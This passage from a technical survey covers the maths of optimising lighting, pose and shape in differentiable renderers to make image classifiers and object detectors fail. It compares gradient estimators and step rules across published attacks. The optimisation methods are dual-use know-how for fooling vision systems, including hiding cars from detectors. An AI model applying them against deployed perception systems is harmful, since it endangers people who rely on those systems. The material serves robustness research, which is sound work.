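Shadows have edges too. At a point in half-shadow, an object blocks part of the lamp, and moving the lamp changes how much is blocked. A derivative that ignores this change misses the shadow's movement. The problem affects derivatives with respect to lamp position and direction, but not brightness, harmonic coefficients or the values in an environment map. For pose and camera, it arises from both outlines and shadows.

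Pal (2019), in *RayTracer.jl*, applies plain automatic differentiation to a renderer that shoots one ray per pixel and leaves edges untreated. In simple scenes, the gradients were good enough to recover a lamp, a camera and the colour of a material from a target image. The positions of triangle vertices generally diverged when Pal optimised them. Zhang, Roussel and Jakob (2023), in *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry*, judge that untreated visibility changes distort gradients so badly that even basic optimisation fails. One of their examples is the rotation of a light source.

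### Sampling the edges

*Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling* (Li, Aittala and colleagues, 2018) corrects the derivative by splitting it into two parts. Its program, Redner, differentiates the colours of ordinary rays as before. It then picks points on the outlines, compares the colours on the two sides, and multiplies the difference by the speed at which the edge moves. In the pixel above, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the edge moves at the same speed as the object, which gives the missing 0.8. For shadows, it does the same with the edges that lie in front of the lamp when viewed from a surface point.

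The gradient estimate is unbiased, so its average over many runs approaches the true derivative. Single runs are noisy, because the program can miss important edges, especially the edges of shadows from small lamps. In one scene, a nearly noise-free gradient took 1,024 samples per pixel and about 40 minutes on a six-core machine. Li and colleagues usually used four samples per pixel, since many rough steps can be as effective as fewer exact ones. Computing the gradient takes roughly 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the image alone.

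Li and colleagues also used Redner to attack a standard classifier, which initially labelled a stop sign in their scene "street sign" with 53% confidence. They optimised 2,256 parameters together, including the sign's vertices, position and rotation, the camera's pose, the light's intensity and the sun's position. After five iterations the top label was "handrail". After 25, "street sign" and "traffic light" had a combined confidence of 3.4%. This is one of the few attacks that optimise light by gradient, but only a handful of the parameters controlled the light, and nobody measured its share of the effect. Li and colleagues do not present the attack as robust, because their computer-generated scene differs statistically from real photographs.

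*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* also used Redner, to turn three existing pixel attacks into scene attacks.

### Moving the samples with the edge

Loubet, Holzschuch and Jakob (2019), in *Reparameterizing Discontinuous Integrands for Differentiable Rendering*, avoid the search for edges. Their method lets the sample points move along with the object, so that an edge never passes over a sample. They explain it in one dimension. Let k be a smooth, bell-shaped weight, and let an object cover everything to the right of θ. The covered weight is

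∫ k(x) dx over x > θ

The limit of this integral moves with θ, which is what automatic differentiation misses. Substituting x = y + θ gives

∫ k(y + θ) dy over y > 0

The integration limit is now fixed at zero, and θ appears only inside the smooth function k. Differentiating gives −k(θ), which is correct because moving the object's edge to the right uncovers a strip of that weight.

A real scene has many edges that move in different ways, so no single substitution works for all of them. The method groups rays into narrow bundles and, for each bundle, traces four test rays, estimates which surface is blocking the view, and rotates the samples to follow that surface. The gradient is biased if the estimate is wrong, or if a bundle contains two outlines that move differently. Narrower bundles reduce the bias, but fewer of them contain an edge, so the noise increases. Loubet and colleagues reduce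 this noise by tracing rays in similar pairs.

In the paper's tests, the average error was between 0.3% and 5.1% of the largest gradient value. Errors were highest for a shadow on a matt floor (3.7% to 5.1%), which matters for attacks that move a lamp. The method is about six times slower than a differentiable renderer that ignores edges.

Neither this method nor Redner supports point lights, because a light with no size is either fully visible or fully hidden from any given point in the scene. Li and colleagues use a small glowing surface instead. An attacker who models lamps as point lights, as Zeng and colleagues did in Blender, would have to make the same substitution.

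Loubet and colleagues built their method into version 2 of the Mitsuba renderer. Version 3 instead uses the projective sampling of Zhang, Roussel and Jakob, which returns to sampling edges but finds them with less computation. It moves light paths that the renderer has already traced onto nearby outlines, and keeps a map of where edges matter. Compared with an earlier method, the simpler version of this map reduced errors by a factor of 8.1 on average, and a version that adapts to the scene by a further factor of 2.7.

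The tutorial *Projective sampling integrators*, from Mitsuba 3's documentation, shows how much the map matters. It optimises a bent wire using only the two shadows the wire casts on walls. At 1,024 samples per pixel, the gradient estimate is close to the truth with the map and very far off without it.

### Blurring the picture or inventing a gradient

Faster renderers change the problem instead of solving it. Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Differentiable Rendering*, describe two approaches.

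OpenDR, the first program of its kind, keeps the sharp image and approximates the gradient by comparing neighbouring pixels. The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer does something similar but also takes the loss into account. Li and colleagues tested both on a flat plate with a lamp close to it. When the plate slides sideways under a fixed lamp, the bright spot stays where it is, so only the plate's borders should have a non-zero derivative. Both programs also gave non-zero derivatives around the bright spot, because they treated the variation in light as a pattern painted on the plate. This error is a problem for attacks that combine lighting with pose.

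Soft Rasterizer makes rendering differentiable by blurring the image. Every triangle contributes a little colour to pixels outside its outline, and the contribution fades with distance. Hidden triangles can contribute too, with a weight that depends on their depth. Colours then change smoothly as a triangle moves, so ordinary differentiation works and even distant pixels can contribute to a vertex's gradient. The gradient has no sampling noise and is exact for the blurred image, but the blur makes it biased for the sharp one. A network might give the wrong output for the blurred image but the right one for the sharp image, so an attacker should retest the final scene with a sharp render.

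| Method | Picture | Error in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-derived shading, Liu and colleagues | Sharp, no shadows | None for light; outlines missing for shape |
| OpenDR and Neural 3D Mesh Renderer | Sharp, no shadows | Biased near edges and where light varies |
| Soft Rasterizer | Blurred | Exact for the blurred picture only |
| Edge sampling, Li and colleagues | Realistic | Unbiased but noisy |
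| Moving samples, Loubet and colleagues | Realistic | Slightly biased and noisy |
| Projective sampling, Mitsuba 3 | Realistic | Noisy, far less so with the map |

An attacker can reduce noise in the gradient by averaging several renders or taking smaller steps, but averaging doesn't remove bias.

### Networks and photographs in place of a renderer

Zeng and colleagues obtained gradients for normals, environment maps and materials from a neural network trained to imitate a renderer. Such a network is easy to differentiate, but the result is the derivative of the network rather than of the renderer. Liu and colleagues object that such a network is biased towards the style of its training images and gives inaccurate derivatives. The derivatives can be inaccurate even when the network reproduces the image closely. If its brightness for a patch is wrong by 0.01 · sin(100s), where s is the lamp's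 intensity, the brightness is never off by more than 0.01, but the derivative can be off by 1, four times the correct value of 0.25 in the patch example.

Other learned scenes are fitted so that their rendered views match photographs. A radiance field stores a colour and a density for every point in space. Density can fade gradually, so the picture changes smoothly, which mostly removes the edge problem. Gaussian splatting builds the scene from soft blobs, with much the same effect. Lou and colleagues prefer it because radiance fields are slow, need a lot of memory and reproduce less detail.

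Splatting computes a pixel's colour by blending the blobs from front to back. If the front blob has colour 0.8 and opacity 0.6, and one behind it has colour 0.2 and opacity 0.5, the pixel is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.52 on a black background. Every factor is smooth, so the pixel has derivatives with respect to each blob's colour, opacity and position.

An ordinary radiance field or splat has no separate lighting parameters for an attack to optimise, because its fitted colours combine the surface and the light recorded in the photographs. The relightable splatting of Lou and colleagues separates the two. They don't use its gradient to design the light, although the same chain rule would give the gradient with respect to the light through the rendering of the car. The background would be harder, because a separate pretrained network relights it.

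Separating lighting from surface colour is also ambiguous. An albedo of 0.5 under a light of 1 produces the same pixel as an albedo of 0.25 under a light of 2, but the derivative of the pixel with respect to the light is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A reconstruction that recovers the wrong pair therefore reproduces the photograph perfectly but gives the attacker a wrong gradient. Lou and colleagues found separation over a whole scene unreliable enough that they attempted it only for the car.

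### Two renderers in one picture

To avoid choosing between realism and derivatives, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, used one renderer of each kind. Their attack designs a pattern that hides a car from object detectors. A differentiable renderer draws the patterned parts of the car, and a physically based renderer draws everything else from the same viewpoint. The program then joins the two:

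x = P · x_d + (1 − P) · x_p

- x_d is the image from the differentiable renderer.
- x_p is the image from the physically based renderer.
- P is a mask, equal to 1 on the patterned parts and 0 elsewhere.

They make the mask by rendering the car in two shades of grey, without directional lights so that reflections can't blur the difference between the shades, and splitting the result at a threshold.

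The gradient passes only through x_d. This suits a painted pattern, which affects few pixels outside the mask, but it would suit a lighting attack badly. Changing a lamp also changes x_p, but the sum for Jᵀg would leave out every pixel outside the mask. In the example with two patches, if only the first were inside the mask, the attacker would compute −0.75 instead of +0.25 and dim the lamp instead of brightening it.

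### Renderers that give no gradient

When no derivative is available, the attacker can still measure one. The method that Zeng and colleagues used with Blender is known as central differences. At two renders per parameter, its cost grows quickly:

| Variables | Renders for one full gradient |
|---|---|
| 14 scene parameters, Zeng and colleagues | 28 |
| 147 lighting coefficients, Liu and colleagues | 294 |
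| 2,256 parameters, Li and colleagues | 4,512 |
| 30,000 vertex coordinates | 60,000 |

At two seconds per render, each step takes about a minute for the first row and 33 hours for the last. Pal considers the method nearly infeasible above 50 parameters.

To save time, Zeng and colleagues allowed each step to update only a random subset of the parameters. A step that updates four of the 14 needs eight renders. They borrowed the idea from ZOO, a pixel attack that estimates derivatives for a few random pixels at a time. Like ZOO, they used the optimiser Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step according to its past derivatives. Each step is faster, but the attack needs more steps to reach every parameter.

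Central differences account for edges, because an edge moves between the two renders, but the estimate depends heavily on h, the size of the nudge. In the pixel with four sample points, the edge lies at 40% and the true derivative is 0.8. With h = 1% of the pixel's width, no ray changes what it hits, and the estimate is 0. With h = 3%, the edge moves from 37% to 43% and passes the sample at 37.5%. One ray changes colour, the average changes by 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2/0.06 = 3.3. With h = 25%, two rays change colour and the estimate is the correct 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A step that large would be too coarse for parameters whose effect is strongly nonlinear, so the usual remedy is a small h with many more rays.

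Random sampling adds noise to each render, and dividing by a small step h magnifies it. The Mitsuba 3 tutorial uses the same random numbers in both renders, which cancels much of the noise, but it still needs about 4.3 billion samples to produce a reference gradient for one rotation of the wire. Li and colleagues found that finite differences usually needed 100 to 1,000 times as many samples as edge sampling to reach the same accuracy.

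An attacker who has the network's weights and changes only the brightness of fixed lamps can avoid nearly all of this rendering. The image is a sum of one picture per lamp, weighted by the lamps' brightness, so Blender only has to render each lamp once and save the unclipped result. With three lamps, three renders give the exact Jacobian for the whole attack, whereas central differences need six renders at every step. If a lamp moves, Blender has to render its picture again, and the attacker still has to measure derivatives with respect to its position.

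## Raw, normalised and sign-gradient steps

The scene gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The attacker still has to decide how far to move each one, and the common rules for this can send the same lamp to quite different places. Write ∇ for the scene gradient Jᵀg at the current scene θₖ. The rules are:

- Raw-gradient step: θₖ₊₁ = Π(θₖ + α∇)
- Normalised-gradient step: θₖ₊₁ = Π(θₖ + α∇/‖∇‖₂)
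- Sign-gradient step: θₖ₊₁ = Π(θₖ + α · sign(∇))

Here ‖∇‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives), and Π is the projection onto the permitted scenes. The step size α is the distance each parameter moves in a sign step, and the length of the whole move in a normalised step. In a raw step, α only multiplies the gradient, so the length of the move is α‖∇‖₂.

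In the earlier stop-sign example, the scene gradient was +0.02 per degree of compass direction and −0.01 per degree of height. The attacker changed both angles by 5°, which is a sign step with α = 5. A normalised step with α = 5 turns the lamp by 4.5° and lowers it by 2.2°. A raw step with α = 5 turns it by 0.1° and lowers it by 0.05°, and would need α = 224 to match the normalised step.

The length of a raw step also depends on the network's confidence. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct label has probability p, no derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a score is larger than 1 − p. Liu and colleagues attacked a T-shirt that the network recognised with 86% confidence and a banana recognised with 99%. If the two scenes were otherwise alike, the first raw step on the banana would be one-fourteenth as long as the first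 on the T-shirt. Normalised and sign steps would have the same length for both.

### The best move under a given limit

For a small move d, the loss changes by approximately

L(θ + d) − L(θ) ≈ Σᵢ ∇ᵢdᵢ

This sum is the first-order gain. It has no maximum unless something limits d, and each limit leads to a different best move.

Suppose that the move may have a Euclidean length of at most α. The sum equals ‖∇‖₂ · ‖d‖₂ · cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between the move and the gradient. It is largest when ψ = 0 and the move uses its full length, which gives

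d = α∇/‖∇‖₂, with a gain of α‖∇‖₂

This is the normalised step. Now suppose instead that each parameter may move by at most α, whatever the others do. Each term of the sum can then be maximised separately. The term ∇ᵢdᵢ can't exceed α|∇ᵢ|, and it reaches this value when dᵢ = α · sign(∇ᵢ). Adding up the terms gives

d = α · sign(∇), with a gain of α‖∇‖₁

where ‖∇‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives.

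The raw step has no fixed length limit, but it is optimal when the objective penalises the step's squared length. If the attacker maximises Σ ∇ᵢdᵢ − ‖d‖₂²/(2α), setting the derivative with respect to dᵢ to zero gives ∇ᵢ − dᵢ/α = 0, so d = α∇. The first-order gain from this step is α‖∇‖₂².

For the lamp with α = 5, the normalised step gains 0.112 and the sign step gains 0.15. The sign step gains more because it is longer, at 7.1° in total. A normalised step of 7.1° would gain 0.158, but it would turn the lamp by 6.3°, which exceeds a limit of 5° per angle.

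If no derivative is zero, a sign step in n parameters has length α√n, compared with α for a normalised step. Liu and colleagues used 147 lighting coefficients, but only 93 of them affect a matt object. A sign step moves each of those 93 by α and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is 9.6 times as long as a normalised step with the same α. It moves a band 6 coefficient as far as the constant one, although the band 6 coefficient has only 2% of the constant one's weight. A raw or normalised step usually moves the band 6 coefficient much less than the constant one.

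Sign steps therefore suit a box, where every parameter has its own limit, and normalised steps suit a Euclidean ball. Projection can undo part of a step that doesn't match the permitted set. Suppose the stop-sign lamp has reached its limit in compass direction but can still go lower, and the gradient is unchanged. A normalised step of 5° is mostly a change in compass direction, which projection undoes, so the lamp drops by only 2.2°. A sign step lowers it by the full 5°. The attacker can fix the normalised step by setting a parameter's derivative to zero whenever the parameter is at its limit and the step would push it further out.

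With a very large α, raw and sign steps end at the same point in a box. Every parameter with a non-zero derivative overshoots its range, and projection returns it to the endpoint determined by the sign of its derivative. The two rules therefore differ only when α is small enough to keep some parameters inside their ranges.

### Watts and radians

All pixel values have the same unit and range, so a pixel attacker can use one step size α for all of them, but scene parameters can be in watts, radians or metres, and some have no unit.

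Suppose that a lamp has two parameters, its power and its angle. The loss rises by 0.02 per watt and by 3 per radian, and α is 0.1. In these units, the angle's derivative is 150 times as large as the power's. The attacker could instead measure each parameter as a fraction of a sensible range, say 100 W and 1 radian. One unit of power is now 100 W, so its derivative becomes 2. The derivative for the angle is still 3. The three rules give:

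| Rule | Step in watts and radians | Step after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.002 W and 0.3 rad | 20 W and 0.3 rad |
| Normalised | 0.0007 W and 0.1 rad | 5.5 W and 0.083 rad |
| Sign | 0.1 W and 0.1 rad | 10 W and 0.1 rad |

The lamp, the network and α are the same in both columns. All three attacks change the power noticeably after rescaling but barely change it before. A researcher who looked only at the results before rescaling might conclude that the network is robust to brightness.

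By the chain rule, dividing parameter i by a scale sᵢ multiplies its derivative by sᵢ, and converting the step back to the original units multiplies it by sᵢ again. A raw step is therefore multiplied by sᵢ², which is why 0.002 W became 20 W. A sign step is multiplied only by sᵢ, because it uses only the derivative's sign. A normalised step is multiplied by sᵢ² and then divided by the new length of the gradient, so rescaling one parameter changes the steps of all the others.

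The choice between degrees and radians has a large effect too. The derivative of 3 per radian is 0.052 per degree. With α = 0.1, a raw step moves the lamp by 17° if the program works in radians, and by 0.005° if it works in degrees.

A sign-step size such as α = 0.1 is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the scales of the parameters. An obvious choice is to divide each parameter by the width of its permitted range, so that sign steps cross every range in the same number of iterations. With Liu and colleagues' limits, a sign step of a tenth of each limit would be 0.01 for a lighting coefficient and 0.0002 for a vertex coordinate.

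Another choice is to scale the parameters so that one unit of each changes the picture by the same amount. This accounts for the effect on the network's input. But on a matt object, a coefficient in band 6 would get steps 16 times as long as one in band 2, because it affects the picture so much less. The light could then become extreme, or negative in some directions, while the object's appearance hardly changed. Choosing a scaling means deciding which changes to a scene count as equally large, which can't be determined from the gradient.

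Parameters without units also need scaling. In *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport*, Beresna and Fiume (2026) used scene gradients to rank the materials in a room by their influence on a measurement such as glare. One measurement was a classifier's score for "folding chair", so they computed the same kind of gradient that an attacker would. To check their rankings for glare and average brightness, they took a small step (α = 0.01) along the gradient for one parameter at a time. The measured changes in glare followed the ranking.

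However, Beresna and Fiume found that a uniform step had very different effects on different physical quantities, such as reflectance and refractive index. They attribute this to the nonlinear equations for reflection and leave adapting the step size to each parameter for future work. The parameters' ranges probably matter too, since reflectance runs from 0 to 1, whereas the refractive index is about 1.3 for water and 2.4 for diamond. Their ranking of parameters also depends on scale, because it is based on the size of the derivatives. In the lamp example, the derivative for the angle is 150 times that for the power in one set of units and 1.5 times in the other.

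### Momentum and Adam

The rules so far use only the current gradient. Momentum also uses past ones. The attacker keeps a running total

m ← μm + ∇

and steps along m instead of ∇. A typical value of μ is 0.9. If the gradient stays constant, m grows to 1/(1 − μ) = 10 times the gradient, so raw steps become ten times as long. If the gradient keeps changing direction, most of the contributions cancel.

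This cancellation is useful when the renderer produces noisy gradients. Suppose a parameter has a true derivative of 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single estimate has the wrong sign 46% of the time, and a sign step then moves the parameter the full distance α in the wrong direction. If the noise is independent from step to step, the sign of m is eventually wrong only about 33% of the time. A raw step hardly moves a parameter whose estimated derivative is small, so a wrong sign there does less harm, but a single very large noisy value can move the parameters across the permitted set. Gradient clipping is a compromise that leaves short gradients unchanged and shortens long ones to a fixed length.

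Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)∇

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)∇²

θ ← θ + α · m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

- m averages the recent derivatives and v averages their squares.
- m̂ and v̂ are the same averages, corrected for having started at zero. After k steps, m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵏ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵏ).
- β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages forget, usually 0.9 and 0.999.
- ε is a tiny number, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Here it has nothing to do with the size of a norm ball.

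On Adam's first step, m̂ = ∇ and √v̂ = |∇|, so each parameter moves by almost exactly α in the direction of its derivative's sign, as in a sign-gradient step. Later steps are smaller when the derivative changes sign. If a parameter's derivative is 3 on the first step and −1 on the second, then m̂ is 0.89 and √v̂ is 2.24, so the second step is 0.4α upwards even though the latest derivative is negative.

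Multiplying every derivative of a parameter by 100 also multiplies m̂ and √v̂ by 100, so Adam's step stays the same apart from the effect of ε. Adam doesn't remove the problem of units, because with α = 0.001 the first step is still 0.001 W for the lamp's power and 0.001 radians for its angle. Adam is also common for recovering a scene from a target image, and *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (2026) gives it as the example of an optimiser for that task.

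### One step length for each group of parameters

An attack on light and shape together may have three parameters for a lamp and 30,000 for vertices. In a single normalised step, both groups share one length α, so whichever has the larger gradient takes most of it. The attacker can avoid this by normalising each group separately:

θ_b ← θ_b + α_b∇_b/‖∇_b‖₂

Here b labels a group, such as all angles or all vertices, and α_b is the length of that group's move. This is the best first-order move when each group has its own Euclidean limit, because the derivation above applies to each group separately. It gains Σ α_b‖∇_b‖₂. The move reduces to the normalised step when all parameters are in one group, and to the sign step with a separate α for each parameter when each is in its own group.

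If the same lamp has a second angle with a derivative of 4 per radian, the attacker can put the two angles in one group with a step length of 0.1 radians, and the power in another with a step length of 10 W. The gradient for the angles is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the angles move by 0.06 and 0.08 radians. The power moves by 10 W. The predicted gain is 0.1 × 5 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.7.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Block-Normalized Gradient Method*, tested this idea for training neural networks, where gradients can differ greatly in size from layer to layer. They normalised each layer's gradient and then applied momentum or Adam. On the CIFAR-10 set of small images, a 110-layer network's error fell from 7.07% to 6.28% with momentum but rose from 6.75% to 7.29% with Adam. This is only indirect evidence for scene attacks, which have far fewer parameters and a different objective, but it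 suggests that normalising gradients by group doesn't help every optimiser.

Yu and colleagues also tried making each group's step proportional to the size of its parameters. This gave the lowest error in both cases, 5.87% with momentum and 6.71% with Adam. In scenes, proportional steps suit brightness, because a 1% change means the same for a weak lamp as for a strong one. They make little sense for angles, because a lamp at 0° could never turn, while the same lamp described as being at 360° would take long steps. A harmonic coefficient that starts at zero would also stay there.

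### Step settings in lighting attacks

Liu and colleagues write their update as a raw gradient step. Most of their attacks needed fewer than 10 iterations, so their steps were probably large enough to cross the region where the network was right. To produce lighting for adversarial training, they used a step size of 0.05 "along the direction of lighting gradients", which could describe either a raw or a normalised step. They capped the iterations at 30 to loosely limit the change in lighting and avoid extreme results such as turning the lights off. Under this cap, normalised steps could move the light by at most 1.5 in Euclidean length, while the distance covered by raw steps would depend on the network's gradients.

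Zeng and colleagues took up to 120 sign-gradient steps with their differentiable renderer. They used step sizes of 0.003 for lighting and material, 0.004 for surface normals and 0.002 for the pixel attack they ran for comparison. They added momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which pulls parameters very slightly towards zero.

The paper does not specify the order in which it combines momentum and signs, which affects how far a lighting parameter can move. If the program takes the sign of the momentum, the parameter moves by 0.003 at each step and by at most 0.36 in 120 steps. If it adds up the signs with momentum, the steps can grow to 0.03 and the parameter can move about 3.3, roughly nine times as far. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose between the two methods.

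For the Blender scenes, Zeng and colleagues set Adam's step size to 0.002 for classification and 0.01 for question answering. They allowed 500 steps on AlexNet and the question-answering network, and 200 on the deeper ResNet-34 classifier. They give one step size for all 14 classification parameters. Unless they rescaled the parameters, a colour value and a lamp position both moved by about 0.002 per step. In 200 steps, the lamp could then move roughly 0.4 units along each axis, or less if some steps didn't update its position. That would barely change the lighting on an object several units away.

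Explicitly normalised steps on light appear in attacks that use a projector. *SPAA* (2020) treats the projected image as the attacker's variable, with 256 by 256 pixels in three colours. A neural network, trained on 500 pairs of projected and photographed images for each scene, predicts what the camera will see, and gradients pass through this network. The attack runs for 50 steps and chooses between two moves:

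- If the target label's probability is below 0.9, or the visible change is still below a chosen threshold, it takes a normalised step of length 2 to make the target label more probable.
- Otherwise, it takes a normalised step of length 1 that brings the camera's picture closer to the original.

After each move, it clips the projector's pixel values to between 0 and 1. A move of length 2 is spread over 196,608 values, so if they all changed equally, each would change by 0.0045, about one level of an 8-bit image.

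Normalising makes sense here because the two steps follow gradients of different quantities, a probability and a distance between pictures. Fixing the step lengths at 2 and 1 sets the balance between them regardless of the gradients' sizes. Normalising also helps the attack start, because when the target label has a probability of 0.001, the derivatives of that probability with respect to the network's scores are at most about 0.001, and a raw step would be tiny. The researchers also tried optimising a weighted sum of the two goals, but it worked less well than alternating between them. *CAPAA* (2025), a later projector attack, also has separate step sizes for fooling the classifier and for staying inconspicuous.

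*Light as Deception* updates the colours of its light by α · sign(∇/‖∇‖). This is an ordinary sign step, because dividing the gradient by a positive number doesn't change any signs, so the normalisation has no effect. The same applies to the second stage, which adjusts each pixel of the image that describes the light.

Several papers print an update that steps in the wrong direction. Zeng and colleagues want to minimise the probability of the correct label, but their formula adds the gradient of that probability, which would raise it. The signs printed in *SPAA* would make the target label less probable. Both papers report successful attacks, so their code presumably stepped in the right direction. An implementer can catch the error by taking one very short step and checking that the loss goes up.

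### Three attacks on the same scenes

Direct comparisons of step rules on scene parameters are rare, but Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues made one in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*. They rendered 3,670 test images of objects from 12 classes, such as cars and boats, and perturbed the objects' vertices and pose using three pixel attacks adapted to scene parameters.

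The first attack is iterated FGSM, which takes sign-gradient steps. It has no projection, so only the number and length of the steps limit how far the parameters can move. The second attack, which the paper calls gradient descent, takes raw-gradient steps with projection. Both attacks differentiate the network's score for the correct label instead of the cross-entropy, which would make the raw steps very short when the network is confident. The attacks should lower this score, but the printed formulas add its gradient, the same sign error as in the papers above.

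The third is the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that produces a wrong label. Written as a maximisation, its objective is

−‖π‖ − c · max(S_y − S_other, 0)

- π is the change in the scene parameters.
- S_y is the network's score for the correct label, and S_other is the highest score of any other label.
- c sets the weight of the second term and was 0.1.

Once the network is wrong, the second term is zero and the attack only makes the change smaller. Jain and colleagues print the two scores the other way round, which suits a targeted attack, although they describe theirs as untargeted. They also give two different norms for measuring π. The attack uses Adam to compute its steps.

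All three attacks ran for five iterations. Jain and colleagues used separate step sizes for vertices and pose. They chose these by looking at the results, with three people independently judging whether the images remained realistic. For the VGG-16 classifier, the sign attack moved vertices by 0.002 and pose by 0.15 per step. For the ResNet-50 classifier, they tripled the pose step of every attack.

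| Attack | Pose step size, VGG-16 | Accuracy, VGG-16 | Pose step size, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.986 | – | 0.997 |
| Sign steps | 0.15 | 0.529 | 0.45 | 0.468 |
| Raw steps with projection | 0.20 | 0.657 | 0.60 | 0.612 |
| Carlini-Wagner with Adam | 0.30 | 0.485 | 0.90 | 0.697 |

Carlini-Wagner was the strongest attack on VGG-16 and the weakest on ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues conclude that the choice of settings affects how well each method works, and their settings did allow some attacks larger changes than others. If the pose steps are in radians, like the random rotations they sampled for comparison, five sign steps on VGG-16 can turn an object by up to 43° about an axis, five Adam steps can turn it by about 86°, and projection limits the raw attack to 57°.

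The measured changes in the pictures support this explanation. For cars, the largest class with 1,549 images, the attack that changed the pictures most on each network also left the lowest accuracy. The paper reports the change as the LPIPS distance between the original and attacked pictures. On VGG-16, this distance was 0.46 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.45 for sign steps and 0.41 for raw steps, and accuracy was 0.353, 0.402 and 0.589 respectively. On ResNet-50, sign steps produced the largest distance (0.52) and the lowest accuracy (0.267), while Carlini-Wagner produced the smallest distance (0.41) and the highest accuracy (0.683). A fairer test would give all three attacks the same permitted set and tune each one's step size within it.

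The results for vertices alone fit the derivation better. Sign steps reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 0.862, while raw steps reduced it only to 0.897, even though the raw step size was five times as large (0.01 against 0.002). A sign step moves each of thousands of coordinates by the full 0.002, whereas a raw step multiplies 0.01 by derivatives that may be very small, because each vertex affects only a few pixels.

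Jain and colleagues also attacked a system that detects cars in street scenes, using sign steps with a different size for each of six kinds of parameter. The sizes ranged from 0.01 for a car's position and rotation to 0.25 for weather and time of day. Changing one kind of parameter at a time hardly affected the detector. Its mean average precision, a score that combines missed and false detections, started at 99.4 and never fell below 98.2. Changing position, rotation and shape together lowered it to 65.9.

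Jain and colleagues report that changing the environment lighting did not alter accuracy in their VGG-16 experiments, and they left it out of their results. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues, who fooled a similar classifier by changing only the light. But Jain and colleagues list step sizes only for vertices and pose, so the light may have been harmless in these scenes, or five steps may have been too short to change it much.

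## When these steps converge

An attack can converge in three senses. In the weakest, it reaches a scene that makes the network give a wrong answer, and most attacks stop there. In a stronger sense, it reaches a stationary point, where no small permitted change to the scene raises the loss to first order. In the strongest, it finds the permitted scene with the highest loss.

The loss roughly indicates when an untargeted attack reaches the first goal. While the correct label has a probability above 50%, no other label can be more probable, so the network is always right at a loss below ln 2 = 0.69. With 1,000 labels, the network must be wrong once that probability drops below 0.1%, which corresponds to a loss of 6.9. Liu and colleagues got a network to classify a T-shirt as a miniskirt at a loss of 1.56, and didn't need to find a light that raised the loss further, though one may well have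 existed.

Claiming that a network is robust requires meeting the third goal, because the guarantee Mądry and colleagues describe concerns the highest loss in the permitted set. An attack that stalls at a lower loss shows only that this attack failed. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) note in *signSGD* that finding the global optimum of a non-convex function is generally intractable, so theorists usually settle for convergence to a stationary point.

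A stationary point can even be the worst place for the attacker. When a lamp faces a matt patch squarely, the derivative of the patch's brightness with respect to the lamp's angle is zero. If darkening the patch would raise the loss, the attack starts at a local minimum of the loss, and none of the three step rules moves the lamp. A tiny random change to the angle gets the lamp moving.

### A peak in one dimension

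Suppose the loss depends on one parameter t and equals its maximum minus t²/2, so it peaks at t = 0 and its derivative is −t. The table shows three attacks starting from t = 0.25, where k is the step number. With only one parameter, a normalised step is the same as a sign step.

| Step k | Sign step, α = 0.1 | Raw step, α = 0.1 | Sign step, α = 0.1/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
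| 1 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.203 | 0.079 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.164 | −0.028 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.148 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.030 | −0.016 |

The fixed sign step gets close to the peak quickly and then bounces between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. The raw step shrinks t by 10% each time, so it starts slowly, but its error keeps shrinking toward zero. The decaying sign step also crosses the peak repeatedly, but its steps get smaller.

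Raw steps can also jump back and forth across the loss's peak. If the curvature there is c, a raw step multiplies t by 1 − αc, which brings it closer to the peak only when α is below 2/c. Here c = 1, so with α = 2.5 each step multiplies t by −1.5, and the parameter moves away until it reaches a limit of its range, then jumps between the two limits.

The fixed sign step always ends up alternating between two points 0.1 apart, and the starting value determines which two. Starting from 0.28, for example, they are 0.08 and −0.02. The better point is at most 0.05 from the peak, but the other can be almost 0.1 away. An attack that returns the last scene may therefore fall short of the peak value by nearly 0.005, while one that keeps the best scene found so far falls short by at most 0.00125.

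If the attacker needs only one wrong answer, and the scenes that produce it cover an interval wider than a step, keeping the best scene makes the bouncing harmless. If the network is wrong only when t is within 0.03 of zero, the fixed sign step never lands in this interval. The decaying step lands in it on the third move and the raw step on the 21st.

The attacker also needs accurate losses to pick the best scene. If 30 scenes are equally good and rendering noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each measured loss, the highest measurement will be about 0.2 too high on average. Rendering the leading candidates again with more samples corrects this.

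Projection can stop the bouncing. If t must stay between 0.1 and 0.4, fixed sign steps take it from 0.25 to 0.15 and then to 0.05, which projection moves back to 0.1. Every later step also ends at 0.1, the best permitted value. Fixed sign steps therefore have trouble with peaks inside the permitted set, but not with parameters that the loss pushes against a limit.

### Schedules and stopping rules

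Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, gives the classical conditions on a decaying step size for normalised steps:

Σ αₖ = ∞ and Σ αₖ² < ∞

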